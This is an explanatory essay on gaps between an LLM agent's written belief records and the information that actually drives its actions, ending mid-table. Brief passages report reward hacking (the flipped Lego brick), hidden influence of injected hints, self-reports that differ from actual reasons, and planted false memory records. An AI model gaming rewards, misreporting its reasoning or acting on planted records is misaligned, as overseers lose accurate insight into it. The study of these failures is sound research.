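# Gaps between an AI agent's recorded beliefs and the information it actually uses

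## How an agent records beliefs and what else its model reads

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to choose actions, carries them out, and returns the results to the model. People use agents to write software, search the web, process documents and do office chores like paying bills. The language model keeps nothing between calls. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) explains that a model by itself maps a prompt to a response, while an agent runs the model in a persistent loop and accumulates state.

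Part of that state is often a written account of what the agent takes to be true, such as a file of notes or a database of facts. Each statement in it is a belief record, and the file, database or stretch of text that holds the records is the belief store. (Whether such a statement should be called a belief is a separate question.) People who want to explain or change an agent's behavior tend to open the belief store first, because it is short, readable and usually easy to edit. But the model also takes in instructions, past conversation and tool output, and it draws on what it learned in training. The information in use, meaning whatever information affects what the agent does, can therefore be outside the store and even contradict it.

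### One step of the loop

In an invented example, a payments agent settles supplier invoices for a company. On Monday it looks up invoice 4417 in the company's ledger, finds it open, and writes "Invoice 4417: unpaid" in its belief store. On Wednesday a clerk pays the invoice by hand. On Thursday the finance manager tells the agent to settle any outstanding invoices.

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. On Thursday the harness first searches the belief store for records relevant to the request and finds Monday's record. It then assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for one call. (A model "reads" something only in the sense that the text is in its context.) The model responds with text, which can include a request to run a tool. Here it requests the ledger entry for invoice 4417. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness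 intercepts the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the context, and how the model continues from there. The result is "Invoice 4417: paid, Wednesday." The context for the next call therefore contains Monday's record and Thursday's conflicting tool output.

The last step is to update the store. The agent could now replace "unpaid" with "paid", but in the example it leaves Monday's line unchanged. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) treats acting and updating as a feedback loop, because the agent's decisions determine what it writes, and those entries shape its later decisions. A bad entry can therefore do damage for many steps.

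The loop's control flow fits into a few lines of code in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which applies it to robots. The task ends when a response requests no tool. Harnesses differ mostly in when they consult the store. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that some agents retrieve records once, at the start of a task, while others do so at every step or when something triggers it. In the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues describe, the harness loads the main rule files in full before the loop starts. It loads a rule file in a subdirectory only when the agent touches files there, and ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them. Whether a record is in the context can therefore depend on what the agent has done so far.

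### Notation

Some notation keeps the different sources of information apart. Write the context as

c = (i, r, b, h, o)

where i is the instructions, b is the current belief record on the matter at hand, and r is whatever other records the harness has retrieved. The interaction history h is the sequence of the agent's past actions and the observations that followed them, and o is the latest tool output. In the second call on Thursday, b is "Invoice 4417: unpaid" and o is "Invoice 4417: paid, Wednesday." If a record fails to reach the context, b is empty. The action a then comes from

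a ~ π(a | c; θ)

which means that the agent draws its action from a policy π, a rule that gives every possible action a probability once the context is fixed. The same context can lead to a payment on one run and no payment on the next. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training set and that normally stay fixed while the agent runs. After the action a new tool output o′ arrives, and the store M becomes M′ = U(M, c, a, o′), where U is whatever procedure the agent uses for updates.

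The formula is close to one in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey by Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), where the action depends on the instructions, the current observation and the retrieved memory. The survey distinguishes the whole store from the part the agent retrieves at a given step. The longer list above also separates b from h, because the two overlap in most agents. According to *PABU* (2026), a paper on training agents to keep compact beliefs, standard agents act on their full history, which the harness feeds to the model as an ever longer prompt. A belief record in such an agent often repeats something the model could get from h, which makes it hard to know which copy affected the action.

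The weights need separate treatment because they are not part of c. A model has absorbed a great deal in training about companies, payment terms, common frauds and so on, and any of it can bear on an action. A complete log of every context would not show it. (Many agents lack even that log: current memory systems assemble an input for the model and keep no record of it, as Zhang and colleagues point out.)

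In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow their weights or their context when the two conflict. They asked five models 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a tool output whose correctness the researchers controlled. When a model's own answer was right and the tool output was wrong, the four models with instruction training kept their own answer in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases. When the tool was right and the model was wrong, they followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1% of cases. So these models mostly followed the context, but a reader could not explain the exceptions from a log of the context. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and the much larger models that companies now deploy may well behave differently.

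### Forms of belief store

The simplest belief store is a file of free-text notes. *How Claude remembers your project*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes two kinds of file. People write standing instructions in one kind, and Claude uses the other for its own notes, which record corrections it has received, the user's preferences, and decisions and deadlines that it could not work out from the code. An index file has one line per note, and the notes are in separate files that the agent opens when it needs them. It is all plain text that a user can edit or delete. The payments agent's "Invoice 4417: unpaid" would fit in such a file unchanged.

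Fact databases break text up further. Mem0, a widely used memory service, extracts individual facts from conversations and indexes them for search. *Mem0* (2025) introduced a version that stores the facts as a graph of entities and relations, and checks for existing relations that a new fact might contradict. This process discards the original wording. When *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, tested the service, the answering model received the 50 most relevant memories for each question as paraphrased facts, without the source text. If the ledger had described invoice 4417 as "unpaid pending credit note", the database might well contain only "invoice 4417 is unpaid".

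A running summary, by contrast, replaces the history. When a conversation approaches the model's input limit, the harness has the model write a summary and then discards the older text, so b replaces most of h. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) calls this method "lossy by design". In its demonstration, an agent read eight long reviews of research on ageing, about 329,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and produced a summary of roughly 2,800 tokens. The summary contained all three of the central facts He looked for and none of three obscure figures from the appendix tables. The pattern is what one would expect, but six details from one run are weak evidence, and the check only searched the summary for strings such as "18".

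Summaries also tend to state the most likely version of events and leave out the uncertainty, a weakness that Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agent-BRACE*. Their agent instead writes a list of separate claims and labels each one on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown".

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an agent that estimates the chance of future events, such as a candidate winning an election. At each step the model rewrites a small structured record that contains a numerical probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. The model generates the new probability without a formula that ties it to the old one and the new evidence, although the record looks like the output of a statistical calculation. In the standard version, the harness appends the belief, the action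 and the search result to the full history, so the model still reads everything that the record condenses.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) goes further and keeps the probabilities outside the model, as an explicit distribution over a finite list of possible states. For invoice 4417, the list might be "unpaid", "paid" and "in dispute", with a probability for each. This distribution is much easier to inspect than a paragraph of prose, but it does not by itself determine what else the model reads.

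### Three ways record and use can differ

**The record does not reach the model.** Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index file, whichever is less. If the payments agent has a similar limit and Monday's line falls past it, b is empty. The agent then checks the ledger, finds the invoice paid and moves on, and the word "unpaid" in its store does not affect the decision.

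That case is harmless, but a small change makes it harmful. Suppose the agent does write "Invoice 4417: paid" on Thursday, and the store keeps Monday's line as well. On Friday someone asks for another round of payments. The harness searches the store for invoice 4417, finds that both lines match equally well, and passes on only the older one, so the agent pays the invoice again. An auditor who opens the store will find the newer line and wrongly conclude that the agent had that information when it made the second payment.

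In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured this kind of failure using real facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the test questions. Both versions were nearly always among the top five results, so a harness that passes on all five usually leaves the model to resolve the contradiction. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies a setting even closer to the invoice example. An agent inherits a one-line belief, but a newer record has since replaced the belief's source. That record enters the context only if the agent uses one of its limited checks on that line.

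Memory systems also miss records even when no versions conflict. Zhang and colleagues studied groups of related coding tasks that should draw on the same stored history. The best of three memory systems included 79% of the shared material in the first recall for every related task, and the other two included 63% and 58%.

**The record reaches the model but does not affect the action.** On Thursday the model's context contains both the agent's record, "unpaid", and the ledger entry, "paid, Wednesday". Suppose the model skips the payment because of the ledger. It would also have skipped the payment if the record had been "paid". (The basic test of a record's influence is to change it and rerun the step.) Skipping the payment was the right outcome because the record was wrong. If the model had followed the record, the company would have paid twice, even though the record would have matched the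 information the model used.

Often, though, the ignored information is correct. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small maze. They describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but chose to walk into it anyway. Those reports were answers to separate questions, not records in a store, but they show that a model can have a fact available without acting on it. *STALE* (2026) tested assistants on 400 scenarios with outdated memories and likewise found that assistants that recognised a memory as outdated did not necessarily apply the updated belief. Anthropic describes its own files as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises users who need to be certain an action is blocked to block it in the harness.

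**The action depends on something the agent never recorded.** The skipped payment is also an example of this, because the agent based it on ledger output that it never copied into its store. Someone who reads the store on Friday will find an open invoice, an instruction to pay open invoices, and no payment. The deciding information could also come from the weights. For example, the model might hold back a different payment because the supplier's new bank details resemble a fraud pattern in its training data. Neither the store nor the context would contain that pattern, and asking the agent for its reasons may not reveal it. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Features to Actions* that an agent's account of its reasoning is a self-report and can differ from what drove the behaviour.

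Unrecorded information also tends not to last. To save space, some harnesses replace old tool outputs with a short placeholder, a technique that Isabella He recommends for results the agent can fetch again. If that happens to the ledger output later on Thursday, the context will still contain "Invoice 4417: unpaid" and a trace of the ledger query, but not the query's result. If the agent then returns to invoice 4417 without checking the ledger again, it may well pay the invoice.

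## When a written record counts as an agent's belief

Suppose the finance manager had made the request on Tuesday, when invoice 4417 was still open, and the payments agent had acted without checking the ledger again. It would have paid because of Monday's line, "Invoice 4417: unpaid". On Thursday, the agent has the newer ledger entry in its context and disregards that line. It seems natural to call the line a belief on Tuesday and odd to call it one on Thursday, although the wording is the same. What people can learn from a belief store therefore depends on what makes a stored sentence a belief.

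### Reading beliefs from stored sentences

On one optimistic view, the program around the model makes a written record count as the agent's belief. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents are easier to interpret and align than earlier AI systems, where aligning a system means giving it goals that match what people want. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short text about its occupation, relationships and goals, and adds its observations to a growing list of sentences. A language model rates the sentences for importance and relevance, selects some of them, and uses those to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose starting text included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party,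 went around the whole town inviting people and asking what they would like to do at the party.

The argument starts with an agent that stores its beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. The program determines when the model receives each sentence and for what purpose, so one sentence works as a belief and another as a goal. The agent then behaves roughly as everyday psychology would predict for someone with those beliefs and goals. If all this holds, a person can find out what the agent is trying to do, and why, by reading its files.

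Stating goals in plain language also avoids a familiar problem with numerical rewards. Researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A language agent can be told to stack the bricks. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the benefits were large enough to cut one estimate of the risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% on milder assumptions. They chose the size of the reductions for illustration, so the figures reflect their confidence in the argument and aren't evidence for it.

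That argument needs only agents that behave as if they had beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further and propose that, for an agent like those in Smallville, believing something amounts to having a sentence with that content in its memory. They rely partly on dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. On that view, a sentence in a file counts as a belief only if the agent also has the matching dispositions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the same requirement to representations inside a model, which count as beliefs only if the model also has robust dispositions to act.

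When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument online, a reader objected that English words in a file need not have their English meaning for the program. A programmer could wrap an agent's task list in a function that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again when the agent reads it. The file would contain "Do not write a poem", and the agent would write one. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that every agent's architecture fixes how it uses its stored text, so a person who knows the architecture can translate the text, in this case by negating each line.

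This reply succeeds for the task list because the reversal happens in ordinary code, which people can read and undo. It is much weaker when the model also receives other text. If "Invoice 4417: unpaid" means that the invoice is unpaid, the translation fits Tuesday's payment but not Thursday's decision to skip it. If it means "paid", it fits Thursday and fails on Tuesday. The harness code fixes how the record b enters the context, but the effect of b also depends on the rest of the context (i, r, h and o) and on the weights θ. A translation that worked every time would have to be a function of all of them:

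T(b; i, r, h, o, θ)

Nobody can recover this function from the harness code. Finding out what it does means running the model.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the ledger entry is also text. Smallville's agents store observations alongside everything else, so on Thursday the payments agent arguably has a newer belief, which is in the context but not in the file. That is a fair answer and a good reason to log the whole context, but it leaves out the weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model's inner workings to human neurons, which are also hard to interpret and which people ignore when they explain each other's actions. This comparison fits facts learned in training badly. When the agent holds back a payment over suspicious bank details, "it suspected fraud" is an ordinary explanation, yet no sentence in its files corresponds to it. Foster accordingly counts the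 model's parameters among the places where an agent's beliefs may be, along with explicit memory, retrieved context and accumulated summaries.

Two of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's supporting assumptions also fit Smallville better than they fit current agents. The first is that the model has no information that its output drives an agent, but a coding agent that requests tools and writes its own notes needs a context that describes both. The second is that the model will not receive biased prompts. Turpin and colleagues had found that a hint such as "I think the answer is (B)" could sway a model's reasoning without appearing in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini did not see this effect when they tried similar hints on GPT-4, but an agent that reads email and web pages takes in text from anyone, including people who want to steer it.

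### Programs that have to check their beliefs

In older agent programs, the link between belief and action is much tighter. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program has separate data structures for its beliefs, its desires and the courses of action it has committed to. In each cycle, an interpreter reads a queue of events, lists the available options, commits to some of them and carries out an action if one is due. It then takes in new events and drops any goals that the program has achieved or can no longer achieve. The options come from a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition for using the plan and a body of steps.

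Rao later designed AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents of this type. A rule for the payments agent might look like this:

`+!settle(I) : unpaid(I) <- pay(I).`

When the program acquires the goal of settling invoice I, the interpreter looks for `unpaid(I)` among the program's beliefs and can select the plan to pay only if it finds that entry. If this is the only plan for settling invoices, deleting `unpaid(4417)` guarantees that the program will not pay invoice 4417. A ledger entry, by contrast, has no effect until other code uses it to change the beliefs. The program's rules therefore guarantee that the belief entry affects what the program does, and an auditor can confirm this by reading them.

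The guarantee does not ensure that the recorded beliefs are true. If `unpaid(4417)` is stale, the program will still act on it and pay twice. The design is also less flexible than a language model. Rao and Georgeff's practical version allowed only simple facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" and no "if". Someone would have to anticipate a case like "unpaid pending credit note" and write a rule for it, whereas a language model can usually make sense of the phrase. Still, the design was practical enough for an air-traffic system that ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once and was tested at Sydney airport on live radar data. Rao and Georgeff point out that a designer can describe a system in terms of beliefs without giving it a data structure for them. They chose to include one because it helps the system communicate with people and should make it easier to build, maintain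 and verify.

### Otto's notebook

A record can guide action reliably even when no interpreter enforces it. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down new information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead. Inga wants to visit too, and she remembers the address. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did too, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her, and "what makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays".

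Otto's notebook clearly plays this role, because he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and automatically endorses what he finds. Clark and Chalmers add, with some doubt, that he consciously endorsed the entry in the past.

Whether an agent regularly consults its store depends largely on the harness, and some harnesses leave it to the model to request a search. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions to language agents. They gave agents a store to use during a trip-planning task. The agents wrote up to 17 items to it in a run but searched it only once, and that search returned at most eight. In the basic version of the experiment, every fact that an agent failed to recall was in the store, but the search had not returned it. Clark and Chalmers consider a similar case, a personal organiser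 whose owner often acts without opening it, and conclude that its contents count less clearly as beliefs.

Whether a record is easily available depends partly on how fast it can be looked up. In another experiment, Khan and Lipizzi had a program check the store before each action to see whether the agent had already done the same thing. They fixed the time available for these checks and varied only the store's response time. With a store inside the agent's own process, none of the 12 actions was redundant. With a delay of 110 milliseconds per lookup, there was no time for any checks, and an average of 7.2 of the 12 actions were redundant. Fast lookup is of little use, though, if the search returns the wrong entry, as it often did in Murshed's tests with outdated facts.

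Automatic endorsement is the hardest condition for a language agent to meet. Otto reads "53rd Street" in his notebook and sets off. A model should not endorse an "unpaid" record when it also receives a newer "paid", but experiments have found that models disregard correct records as well. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that endorsement depends on the loop rather than the store. In the experiment with delays, ordinary code looked up each action and enforced the answer, while in the trip-planning task, whether a stored fact made any difference depended on the model.

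The doubtful condition about past endorsement raises the problem of tampering, since other people can often edit an agent's files. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes an entry that somebody else put in his notebook, but give no general answer. The answer hardly matters for predicting payments, because a planted record can lead to a payment just as a genuine one can.

Otto's case is also simpler than the agent's because the notebook is his only source for the address. The agent has other information in its context and weights, so its record can guide what it does on one occasion and be overridden on another.

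Some philosophers reject the conclusion about Otto. Adams and Aizawa objected in 2001 that no amount of speed or reliability can show that an outside resource is part of a person's thinking and not just an input to it. Khan and Lipizzi accept this objection and claim only that a store can serve the same function as working memory. An auditor can accept it too, because whether the record caused the payment does not depend on where the agent's mind ends.

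### Use as the main criterion

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for beliefs in a language model. The criteria apply to patterns in the numbers that a model computes internally, not to text in a file. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because its behaviour offered them little evidence of its beliefs. Economists can test a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a chatbot cannot collect winnings and may not care about money. An agent that pays invoices offers much more behaviour to study. The right-hand column below adapts the four criteria to a belief store.

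| Criterion | For a representation inside a model | For records in a belief store |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer | The records are mostly correct on matters the agent has been able to check |
| Coherence | It stays consistent when the wording changes and when statements are combined | The store does not list one invoice as both "paid" and "unpaid" |
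| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | A reader can interpret notes on invoices and notes on suppliers in the same way |
| Use | The model relies on it as a belief when it produces output | Changing a record changes the agent's actions in a way that fits the new content |

A person can judge accuracy, coherence and uniformity by reading the store and comparing it with the world. An archive that no harness loads could do well on all three without affecting any of the agent's actions. A record affects behaviour only if the agent uses it, and testing for use requires an intervention.

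Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate such a test with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. Researchers find the internal pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the pattern as a belief. A recommendation to take the apple would be harder to interpret, because it would show that the pattern had some influence, but not the kind that a belief about umbrellas ought to have.

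The equivalent test for the payments agent is to change "unpaid" to "paid" and see whether it stops paying. The tester also needs to know the agent's goals to interpret the result, because actions depend on both beliefs and goals. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, a model that wants to deceive people benefits from true beliefs just as an honest one does, but acts on them differently. An agent instructed to pay a deposit on every order might pay whether the record is "paid" or "unpaid", even if it took the record into account.

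All four criteria are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also be stable over time, and expect the question to become more relevant for models with persistent memory. Agents now have such memory, but stability is tricky to assess. In the invoice example, the effect of Monday's record on the agent changes completely by Thursday, even though its wording stays the same.

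### Stored memory and operative context

*Operative Contexts*, a 2026 paper on agents with long-term memory, centres on the distinction between what an agent has stored and what it acts on. It defines the operative context as the information that actually guides an agent's behaviour, which is close to what "information in use" means here. It also defines silent contextual misalignment, a failure in which outdated, uncertain or otherwise inappropriate information guides an action and the user cannot see this.

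Only some mismatches between record and behaviour are failures of this kind. On Thursday the store is wrong, but the agent acts on the correct ledger entry, so that mismatch doesn't count. Friday's second payment does, because the outdated line guides it and nobody who opens the store can tell. *Operative Contexts* proposes testing, among other things, whether an agent revises its information when sources conflict, keeps information within its proper scope, and preserves uncertainty. An agent would fail the scope test if it applied one supplier's payment terms to another, and the uncertainty test if it treated "probably unpaid" as "unpaid" in later decisions.

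*MemoSync* (2026) reports a study of developers in which twelve participants could not tell which memory a coding agent was following while it worked, and twelve wanted to view and edit the memory it was actually using. The participants' habits made the problem worse, since ten typically copied old context documents into new projects with little revision, which often led to unexpected behaviour, and none maintained the agent's memory continuously.

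In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) urges caution in applying the word "belief" to language models because they work so differently from people. A simple chatbot, for example, cannot look to see whether a pot is full of water. He adds that the need for caution gradually decreases as systems gain capabilities. An agent that can look up an invoice has at least a limited way to check what it has written.

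People can use the word "belief" for practical purposes without settling what minds are. These sources support a working standard in which a record counts as a belief to the degree that it plays a belief's role in action. The agent should tend to act as its goals would require if the record were true, and act differently if the record were different. By this standard, "Invoice 4417: unpaid" is close to a full belief on Tuesday and barely one on Thursday. Agreement between record and action is not enough. If the agent pays in nine runs out of ten with "unpaid" in its store, and still pays in nine out of ten when someone changes the line to "paid", the record doesn't explain the payments, because changing it had no effect on how often the agent paid.

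## How a belief record is written and why it may not reach the model

A belief record can affect a decision only if the agent writes it, the store keeps it and the harness puts it into the context. If the payments agent shortens "unpaid pending credit note" to "unpaid", the record doesn't show that the supplier has promised to reduce the bill. The agent may later merge that record into a general note about the supplier. When someone asks the agent to pay the month's bills, the search may return five other notes and leave that one out.

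| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Conversation and tool output | A short statement | Conditions, doubts, whole facts |
| Storage | The new statement and the existing store | An updated store | Details lost in a merge, facts wrongly overwritten |
| Retrieval | The current request and the store | A few records for the context | Any record that does not match the request |

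In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how often each stage caused errors. Their assistant answered 1,711 questions about long conversations that included images, and got 467 wrong. For each error, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the answer became correct. This identified the source of 394 errors. Of these, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating the store and 38% in answering. The assistant ran on a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably make fewer answering errors.

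### What writing leaves out

Most memory systems use a language model to condense conversations into short statements. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who is "deathly allergic to peanuts" being recorded as "allergic to peanuts". They tested four systems on facts with conditions attached. One invented character, Thorne, builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored version included the clockwork and a motivation chart but omitted the threshold. When a question set Thorne's motivation at 5, the answering model replied that he probably wouldn't start a full build but might tinker. The correct answer was no. Using a stronger language model in the memory systems mostly did not improve their scores.

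Memory systems also leave out many facts. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) fed long simulated conversations to several systems and compared the resulting records with a list of what each system should have stored. Four of the five systems whose records could be inspected captured between 15% and 43% of the listed facts, though they did better on the important ones. The fifth, MemOS, captured 74%, but it also accepted more than half of the false statements the researchers had planted in the assistant's side of the conversation. Several of the researchers also developed MemOS.

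### Storing one conclusion in place of several possibilities

An agent usually sees only part of what is going on. If its calls to an outside service time out, the service may have shut down for good, or it may be limiting how often the agent can call. The textbook approach is to keep a probability P(s | h) for each possible state s of the service, given the interaction history h. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, point out that most memory systems store only the likeliest state,

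ŝ = argmax P(s | h)

and discard the alternatives and their probabilities. The resulting record is the same whether the evidence made that state 51% or 99% likely.

Liao and colleagues' main example is an agent whose calls to a service, API X, time out repeatedly. The agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the service in later sessions. The service may have recovered within a minute, but the agent can't find out without calling it. The agent may also turn the record into a general lesson, "avoid API X", which makes a retry even less likely. The researchers call this self-reinforcing error. Overwriting the record with "API X is operational" helps only until the next timeout, when the agent records a failure again.

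Some simple arithmetic shows why the discarded probabilities matter. Let p be the chance that the service works again, V the gain from a successful call and k the cost of a failed one. Retrying is worthwhile whenever

pV > (1 − p)k

If V is ten times k, a 10% chance of success is enough to justify a retry. An agent that had recorded a 20% probability of a temporary fault would therefore have good reason to retry, but the record "API X failed" suggests that p is zero. A model might still infer that the fault could be temporary, because its training data contains many timeouts that passed. Liao and colleagues use API X as an illustration and did not test it experimentally.

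Their remedy, BeliefMem, stores each conclusion that the evidence has supported as a separate entry with a score. A new conclusion enters with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When a later observation supports it, the score p rises to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

up to a ceiling of 0.99, where d is a language model's estimate of how strong the new evidence is. This formula is known as noisy-OR. If "API X is down" starts at 0.7 and two more timeouts each count as 0.5, its score rises to 0.85 and then to 0.925. If an observation supports a conflicting conclusion about API X, the old score drops to 0.25. On retrieval the model receives up to four conclusions with their scores, so "temporary rate limit" can appear next to "down".

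The scoring formula treats every observation as independent evidence, although the agent learns little more from three timeouts in one minute than from one. Scores for rival conclusions need not add up to 1. Liao and colleagues say the scores are not calibrated, so conclusions with a score of 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

The method nevertheless performed well. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.88% of tasks, compared with 54.03% for the best rival memory system and 22.35% for an agent without memory. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.38 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, only slightly above the 40.99 that Mem0's developers reported for their own system.

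When Liao and colleagues kept only the most likely conclusion on each matter, success on ALFWorld fell from 59.88% to 28.71%. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the scores from the model, it fell only to 51.77%. Most of the benefit there seems to come from showing the model the alternatives rather than their scores. The first drop may overstate that benefit, though, because some rival systems that also store single conclusions did much better than 28.71%.

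In another test, the researchers planted 102 wrong records and then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. The right conclusion overtook the planted one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a store that kept single conclusions, and took an average of 4.75 updates. This is good evidence that BeliefMem can use corrections when they arrive. But the researchers supplied the observations in this test, whereas the agent in the API X example has stopped collecting them.

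### Checking a belief before storing it

Another approach is to keep unsupported conclusions out of the store. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that an agent runs before it acts on a conclusion or stores it. The model first writes four candidate answers with their reasoning, following instructions that encourage different approaches, such as starting from the evidence or from assumptions. The program selects two candidates that differ in structure. The model then audits each step of their reasoning against the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence. It labels any fault it finds, such as a missing assumption or circular reasoning, and sets a condition that a repair must meet. It rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit until it finds no more faults, for at most ten rounds.

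One of their questions was how many seats an arena has. A candidate answer gave 3,700, chosen from an estimated range of 3,500 to 4,000. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a retrieved document. The same check ought to reject "API X failed" and leave a record like "API X timed out three times on Monday morning", which gives the agent much less reason to avoid the service on Tuesday.

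On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, 81.36% of the reasoning had no detected faults after this process. The figure was 24.89% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 36.74% for a method in which several copies of a model debate the answer. This comparison favors the method, because the researchers scored all the reasoning with the same audit procedure that had guided the repairs. Accuracy hardly changed, with 43.7% of answers exactly matching the correct one, compared with 43.1% for debate and 44.0% when the researchers switched off the repair step.

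Better reasoning could still help an agent with a memory, since a lucky guess that gives the right answer on one task may stay in the store and mislead the agent on a later one. The experiments do not settle this, because they tested question answering with models of 3 to 8 billion weights and did not follow stored beliefs into later tasks. A check of this kind also compares a belief only with the evidence available at the time, so "Invoice 4417: unpaid" would have passed on Monday.

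### How errors survive in the store

When a new record arrives, many systems compare it with similar old ones, then add it, merge it or overwrite an old record. Garg and colleagues warn that a system may treat "Dan likes burgers" as contradicting "Dan likes pizza" and fail to store it. In their tests, however, only Mem0 lost many facts at this stage. Systems also fail to replace outdated records, often because they never stored the original fact.

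To see what happens when a record is wrong from the start, Jiang and colleagues used a larger model, with 30 billion weights, and planted false values in 133 cases that their system had previously answered correctly. By the end of the conversation, 80% of the false values were still in memory and 45% of the answers had become wrong, compared with 2% after a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. The model quoted the faulty record as evidence in 97% of the wrong answers. The false values raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or saved image contained the correct fact, and by 10 points when one did.

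The researchers also had the model look for faults in its own memory. Without a hint that the answer was wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the cases with false values. When every version of a record is wrong, the model has nothing in the store to check it against.

### Similarity search

A store can hold thousands of records, so the harness usually passes on only those that best match the request. In the standard method, a separate embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness does the same with the request and compares its vector q with the vector m of each record:

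sim(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Each record's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the request's vector, which is highest when the two point the same way. The harness then passes on the highest-scoring records, often five or ten. Keyword search, the main alternative, scores records by the words they share with the request. Either method should find "Invoice 4417: unpaid" when someone asks which invoices are unpaid.

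The *search* method makes a large difference to accuracy. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested three ways of writing records with three ways of searching them, on 1,540 questions from LoCoMo. Average accuracy was 57.1% with keyword search, 73.4% with similarity search, and 77.2% when they combined the two and had a language model choose among the results. With either of the two better search methods, the way of writing records changed accuracy by at most 8 points, and unprocessed chunks of conversation did better than extracted facts or summaries.

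Garg and colleagues found that storing everything verbatim removed errors made in writing the record, but made retrieval harder when an answer depended on several scattered facts.

### Facts that do not resemble the request

Similarity search relies on a resemblance between the request and the record the agent needs. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents InMind, a benchmark built from cases that lack this resemblance. In one example, a user mentions owning a cat and weeks later asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, so the record should change the answer, but the record and the request share no key word or obvious topic. The language model may well have learned in training that lilies can poison cats, but it can apply that here only if the record is in its context, and the harness selects the records before the model answers.

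Each of the 125 tasks contains a personal fact, a direct question about that fact, and an indirect request whose answer should change because of it. Li and colleagues had language models generate 1,000 candidates from public sources such as food-safety guidance and immigration rules. They discarded 700 because a keyword or similarity score showed an obvious match between fact and request. Further checks, including a review by human experts, left 113, and experts wrote 12 more. The researchers inserted each fact into a history of 47 chat sessions, with 38 sessions between the fact and the test.

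An agent may fail an indirect request because it never stored the fact, because the model doesn't know why the fact matters, or because the search missed the fact. The direct question tests whether the fact is in the store. To test the model's knowledge, the researchers put the fact into the context, and GPT-5-mini answered 84.0% of the indirect requests correctly. To test the search, they checked whether the retrieved context contained the fact, regardless of the model's answer. The table gives the range across six memory systems, all using GPT-5-mini to answer.

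| Result | With a small embedding model | With a larger embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to the direct question | 76.0–99.2% | 76.8–100% |
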